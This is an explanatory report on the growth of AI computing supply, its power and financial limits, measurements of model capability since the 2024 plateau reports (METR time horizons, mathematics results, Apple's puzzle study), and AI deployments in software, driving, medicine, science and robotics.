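Chip supply is growing fast, though no longer as fast as in 2023. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. According to newer figures from Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

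Manufacturing is the main reason that the supply of AI chips can't grow faster. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It also joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step known as advanced packaging. The memory comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In 2024, the bottlenecks were memory and packaging rather than the processors, since a year's output of H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, by value, so they can no longer expand by outbidding other buyers and have to wait for new factories.

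### The moving baseline for rival hardware

The supply of computing power grows through better chips as well as more of them. Epoch AI calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. The gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

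Chips have become faster partly by using fewer bits per number, often 8 or 4 instead of 32. Each halving of the bits roughly doubles their speed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go lower.

Energy efficiency improves more slowly. The same overview gives two conflicting rates: 40% a year, which would double efficiency in about two years, and a doubling every 2.7 years. Other evidence supports the slower rate. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Stanford HAI's figure of a tenfold gain in a decade equals 26% a year.

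Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and speed doubled about every 3.3 years. The number of operations a chip must do per byte to reach its peak speed has therefore doubled about every two and a half years. This growing gap worsens the weakness described in the first section. A rival technology can compete more easily by moving less data than by doing arithmetic faster.

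Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw 8-bit computing power of its chips grew only 2.6 times. Chip specifications alone would therefore understate how quickly conventional hardware is improving at running agents.

Specialized digital chips raise the bar further. Google's TPU gives up some of a GPU's flexibility to concentrate on the arithmetic of neural networks. Epoch AI compared peak performance per dollar at the end of 2025, with the H100 as 1:

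| Chip | Designer | Peak performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 |

The comparison favors Google and Amazon because it uses what they pay to have their chips made, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's profit. Part of the TPU's advantage over the GB300 therefore comes from pricing and would disappear if Nvidia cut its margins. Epoch AI's data don't include Cerebras, which makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. TPUs are now a large part of the market. TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

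If a new kind of chip takes five years to reach the market and conventional chips keep improving at current rates, its competitors will have about seven times today's performance per dollar and three to four times today's performance per watt. A tenfold advantage in energy efficiency in the laboratory today would shrink to about threefold.

### Electricity and sites

Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centers had 29.6 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State and up from 3.6 GW two years earlier. The estimate is the rated power of every AI chip sold, multiplied by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. It is what the chips could draw if all of them were installed and running, which is more than they actually use.

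The largest sites are growing faster than the total, but known plans imply that their growth will slow. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, currently holds the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then. Sites of a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, so there is little time left to start a bigger one and finish it by that date.

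Local opposition could slow construction further. On November 3, 2026, US voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures that passed included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Voters also rejected 13 proposals that would have permitted or endorsed data centers. The only vote against limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

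The result is less sweeping than it sounds, because nine of the 40 measures were only advisory and 21 were in Ohio. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where a dispute is already under way, so the votes don't measure national opinion. A company refused by one town can try another, but good sites are scarce. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that new transmission lines typically take about ten years and that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Losing a site with a good connection may therefore delay a company by years.

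### Money

The cost of training leading models is growing about 3.5 times a year. Together with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, that accounts for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Spending can't rise at this pace for long, because a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years.

Companies have so far found the money for computing. Epoch AI's figures for the chips it tracks add up to sales of about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

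A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the combined capital spending of five big cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings, and investors' willingness to support this will depend on whether the spending earns a return.

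### Checking a 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis put these inputs together and asked how large a training run could be by 2030. It gave a separate range for each constraint:

| Constraint | Largest possible training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Delay limits how much training fits into a few months, because data must pass through a network's layers in order and chips need time to exchange results after each step. Considering all the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

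Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s with a total power capacity of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power (5,000/24), or 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI expected the United States to have about 30 GW for AI by 2030, of which one company could put 26%, or 8 GW, into a single run.

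Two years later, the growth assumptions look sound or too cautious. The chip production forecast implied that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year, and it has grown about 2.5 times a year. Electrical power for AI has grown much faster than expected. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI assumed in a later study, it already had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 requires growth of about three times a year, well below the recent trend.

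Predictions of which constraint would come first have been wrong so far. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded in May that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Electricity could still become the main limit, since new memory factories will eventually open and ballot measures like those in Ohio may spread.

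The assumption that one training run could take about a quarter of all AI capacity looks the weakest. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and answering users. Google, with more chips of its own, might come closer. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, because a developer would then do better to wait for newer chips and methods than to train for longer.

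Even feasible training runs may not happen. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies paused the growth of pre-training partly because they ran out of GPUs and partly because they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

### After spending levels off

If budgets stopped rising, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. At the rates above, that is roughly 1.5 times a year, so a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, estimates that the largest training systems are growing about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, and forecasts a slowdown of this kind near the end of the decade. Fivefold annual growth cannot continue indefinitely, but when it ends depends on investors.

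It is much harder to predict how a slowdown in computing growth would affect capability. Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed once, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. The first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, after that slowdown had begun, and the best scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Better algorithms would still help a developer on a fixed budget. If they kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the combined gain would be about 4.5-fold a year. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so that rate might also fall once compute grows more slowly.

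## Measurements of AI capability since the plateau reports of 2024

Two months after the first reasoning models appeared, several news organizations reported that making models bigger was no longer improving them as much as it had. Those reports can now be checked against two years of later measurements.

### What the reports claimed

Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and championed ever larger models there, then left earlier in 2024 to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. "Plateaued" is the reporters' word, but they quoted him directly as saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". Three people with inside knowledge also told Reuters of delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to outdo GPT-4, which was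 by then nearly two years old.

Shortly before, the technology news site The Information had described one such model, OpenAI's Orion, in a report quoted in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* Employees who had used Orion found that it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but possibly no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Headlines such as Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* went further than the reporting.

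Nobody in these reports said that AI had stopped improving. Much of the Reuters article was about inference-time compute, which the labs were adopting because of the problems with pre-training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave an example from poker, where letting a program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer.

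Both sides had commercial interests. Obsolete pointed out that Safe Superintelligence had much less money than its competitors, which gave Sutskever a reason to play down the importance of size, while the larger companies needed investors to expect steady progress. It judged that returns to pre-training were levelling off but deep learning as a whole was not, and expected capability to keep rising, though more slowly than in the previous dozen years. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* compared the situation to the car industry when gains from better combustion engines slowed and the first hybrids and electric cars arrived.

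The reports therefore support a narrow claim about pre-training, but many readers drew a broader conclusion about AI, which is easier to test. Obsolete also raised a more specific doubt about whether models that did well on exam questions by thinking longer would manage long pieces of work, where errors can accumulate.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability to do longer work with a metric called the time horizon. It gives models tasks whose results a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length.

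Each model then attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

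The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

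Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results up to November 2026. The best public models now reach as much as 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Some of the steps in between were:

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
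| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. METR changed its tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The first and last rows alone imply a slightly slower doubling, about every 4.2 months. Both rates are faster than the rate before the plateau reports. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the earlier long-run doubling time as around 210 days, which is a little over a threefold increase each year.

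### How firm the time horizons are

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. The model had passed nearly all the tasks, so there were too few failures to locate the limit of its ability. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guesses, not measurements. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November figure depends on newer, harder tasks.

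Long tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialists' work. If time horizons keep doubling every few months, the hours needed to measure them this way will double too.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original guess. The comparison is loose because the tasks are new, but it suggests that the jump in February was partly noise.

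Changes in method have also moved the results. In January, METR (2026) reported that a revised set of tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

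*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error of that size would matter a good deal to someone deciding what work to give a model, but it has little bearing on whether progress has stopped. The trend itself could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

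*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to show that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Difficulty for the models barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and outside that range it rises fairly evenly with each doubling of length. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All of the rise in time horizons since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so adjusting for difficulty makes recent progress look more impressive relative to earlier progress.

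### Mathematics

The change in mathematics has been larger still. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest set of problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

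Benchmark problems have known answers, but two results from late 2026 concerned problems whose answers a model could not have found in its training data.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version too, along with an extension of the result to a wider family of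 functions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The other result disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which held that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. In six papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres that match continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar (December 2026) notes in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result is proved in Lean.

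These single achievements are little evidence of how often a model succeeds. The two companies chose the problems, and their models have probably failed on many other famous conjectures. The mathematician Levent Alpöge also helped with the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Still, one success on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is enough to rule out a ceiling near the level of 2024, when the best reasoning models got some high-school competition problems wrong.

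### Steady progress or acceleration

By the second half of 2026, few people disputed that AI capability was still rising. The debate was now about whether it was rising faster, and in particular whether AI was helping to build better AI.

Google's evidence points to a steady pace. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and more organizational investment.

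Progress that is "steady" in Google's sense is far from a plateau, because a steadily rising index and a doubling time horizon can describe the same progress. If every ten points on an index corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, a model family that gained ten points every four months would produce a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon.

Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined in the autumn, suggest instead that progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Since October 2025, capability at the company had been advancing about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research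 probably accounted for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

That last finding bears directly on whether deep learning is near a limit, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to keep information from competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Much of the hidden evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Mowshowitz concedes that a reader looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

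The two companies may be in different positions. Google's account has also shifted. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This could be consistent with the October report, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need growing help from AI to keep its pace constant. But the October report deserves more weight, because it was supported by figures and Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about a product line that was doing well.

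### Apple's puzzle experiment

Benchmarks seldom show why models fail. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to find the point at which models' reasoning breaks down. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because people had scored higher on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while models had scored lower, which could mean that the models had seen the older problems during training.

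The group turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
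- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without reasoning in two matched pairs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium sizes. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds failed nearly every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time but almost never solved the eight-disk version (255 moves). Near the size at which they began to fail consistently, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of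 tokens left. Models given the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, still failed at about the same size.

Critics replied within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test had measured how much a model could write out. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and at around ten tokens a move, a full list would be five times the models' output limit. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens. The comment also objected to using the number of moves to measure difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many choices at every step.

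A worse defect was that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models had been marked down for failing them. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping those puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The rest of the result holds up better than critics allowed. Shojaee and colleagues reply that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit, and that at eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse either. A model that solves the five-disk tower 95% of the time, with the same chance of error at every move, would make about one mistake per 600 moves and should solve the eight-disk tower about two-thirds of the time. The actual success rate was near zero, so the models became less accurate per move as the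 puzzle grew.

A second team repeated two of the puzzles in July 2025. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) broke the Tower of Hanoi into smaller steps to rule out output limits as the cause of failure, and the models still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, models handled more than 100 pairs once the team kept to solvable cases. This result is not decisive, because a boat with four seats makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and these two steps repeat until everyone is across. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. The three-pair puzzle with a two-seat boat takes only 11 crossings, yet the models in Apple's study mostly failed it.

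Whether a program should count as a solution depends on the question being asked. Apple's group wanted to know whether models can follow a long chain of steps unaided, and compared using tools to a student solving an integration problem with software. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is also in many textbooks, so a model can produce it from memory. Someone who wants to know whether deep learning is running out of useful progress has less reason to forbid tools. Alpöge's proof could run to 17 million lines because Lean could reject any step that didn't follow, and a model that makes occasional errors can get very far with such a checker.

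All the models Apple tested had come out by early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Their collapse showed a real weakness in models working without tools in a single answer, but it did not predict how far the next generation would get with tools. There are signs that this weakness has been slower to improve. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures since reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated on that setting, and cautions that about a year of earlier data is too little to be sure.

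### Tasks that no program can score

METR's tasks, FrontierMath and Lean proofs all have results that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning on reasoning works best on this kind of problem. The measurements are therefore most complete where the training method should do best. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress in other areas could be slower without any of these measurements showing it.

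METR's November tests included a few tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level than in coding. Earlier work by METR had found the same gap within programming, where models' success rates fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

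The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmark results and real work is very large. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the models could reliably do only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

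Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation. METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% reliability. The horizon at 80% is always shorter, and with *k* equal to 1 in the formula above, it would be a quarter as long, or about 7 hours. The gap is still more than thirtyfold. Staff also tend to know a project well, while the people METR times start with no background, so a job that takes an employee ten minutes might take a newcomer much longer. Even allowing generously for both, time horizons overstate how much ordinary research work a company can hand over.

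AI's poor performance on messy work is the best remaining support for the claim of a broad plateau, but it is weak support because performance can be poor and still be improving. When METR extended its method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points.

### Whether pre-training levelled off

The narrow claim of 2024 has held up better. Just after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Greenblatt counted several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and saw no very large jump from any of them. Progress still sped up somewhat, with the horizon's doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, during a large expansion of reinforcement learning. This is roughly what someone who believed Sutskever and also expected the new methods to work would have predicted.

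The two causes are difficult to separate because a new model usually differs from the last in its pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and tools, and companies don't publish scores for each stage. Better pre-training also helps reinforcement learning, which fails if no attempt ever succeeds. The closest thing to a separate measurement is the progress of models without reasoning, which on Epoch AI's index has been less than half as fast as that of the best models. Pre-training, better data and other refinements all contribute to that smaller gain.

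Even a clear slowdown in gains from pre-training could have occurred either because returns diminished faster than scaling laws predict or because developers stopped increasing the input. Transformer's reporting on the GPU shortage, described earlier, supports the second explanation, so a developer with more chips might still get further gains from pre-training.

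## Evidence from the range of current applications

Benchmarks test models on tasks that researchers have chosen. Another reply to the claim that deep learning is nearly exhausted looks at what people already use it for. The argument has three steps:

1. One family of methods now serves language, software, driving, medicine and science.
2. Each new field brings data, money and engineers.
3. These resources lead to further progress, so the method is far from exhausted.

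Stanford HAI comes close to making this argument in the first of its main findings for 2026. To support its claim that AI capability "is not plateauing", it cites better test scores, but also the use of AI by 88% of organizations and four in five university students. Only the test scores bear directly on capability, because a product can keep gaining users long after it stops improving.

### Deployments in five fields

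Some of the largest results are in software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

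Software rewrites suit AI particularly well because the old program defines what the new one must do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Neither project required a model to decide what was worth building.

Driverless cars have a longer safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Stanford HAI reproduces an earlier breakdown, through September 2025, whose categories add up to 94 injury crashes for Waymo and 501 for human drivers over the same miles and areas. The biggest difference was at intersections, with 8 crashes for Waymo and 198 for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 44 for Waymo and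 76 for human drivers. The breakdown doesn't show who caused each crash, and Waymo produced the figures for both its own cars and human drivers.

Cars with a low injury rate can still mishandle unusual situations. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Such situations hardly affect the crash statistics, but they can lead regulators to restrict where the cars drive.

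In medicine, AI is starting to make decisions, though only narrow ones. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Even if the reviews of all 500 patients found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.6% (a common statistical rule divides 3 by the number of cases), so the pilot can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones.

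Software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients is much more widespread. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that physicians in several hospital systems spent up to 83% less time writing notes. The evidence for most other clinical uses is limited. Nearly half of the more than 500 studies in one review relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

Some of the best results in science come from small, specialized models. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger. A protein model with 111 million parameters, MSAPairformer, beat the previous leading methods on a standard test. This kind of progress doesn't need enormous training runs, so shortages of chips and text hold it back less. The leading general-purpose models are less dependable in research. In early 2026 they outperformed human chemists,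 on average, in one set of questions but scored below 20% on a test of replicating work in astrophysics.

Household robots are the weakest case. Stanford HAI's summary puts their success rate at 12%, which comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit. The challenge takes place in simulated homes, although Lynch calls these "real household tasks", so the figure is weak evidence of how often a robot would succeed in a real kitchen. On RLBench, a simpler simulation with 18 short tasks and 100 demonstrations of each, the best method succeeds 89.4% of the time.

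Robots have done better in factories, where the surroundings change less. A Figure AI robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, or roughly 72 an hour.

### What each new field brings

These systems share a method. Even robotics, which has usually relied on separate programs for seeing, planning and acting, is moving toward single networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Researchers are trying similar networks for driving.

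New fields do not always bring plentiful or widely useful data. Language models could start from billions of web pages, but every training example for a robot requires either a physical robot or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. Driving data is more plentiful, although a large dataset that Nvidia released in 2025 holds only about 1,600 hours. Data from one field may also be of little use in another, as driving data probably won't help a model write better legal briefs.

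Investors are putting more money into the core technology than its applications bring in, and they expect the applications to earn it back later. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $344.7 billion into AI in 2025, of which $143.2 billion went to infrastructure, models, research and governance. Medicine and healthcare received $11.8 billion, driverless vehicles $7.9 billion and robotics $7.8 billion.

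### How far AI has spread

Use has grown very quickly. OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT had just over 800 million in October 2025 and 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). A monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

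Estimates of the share of people who use AI differ widely. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but this figure comes from a survey of people aged 18 to 64. In Microsoft's data on actual use, the US share was 28.3% in the second half of 2025.

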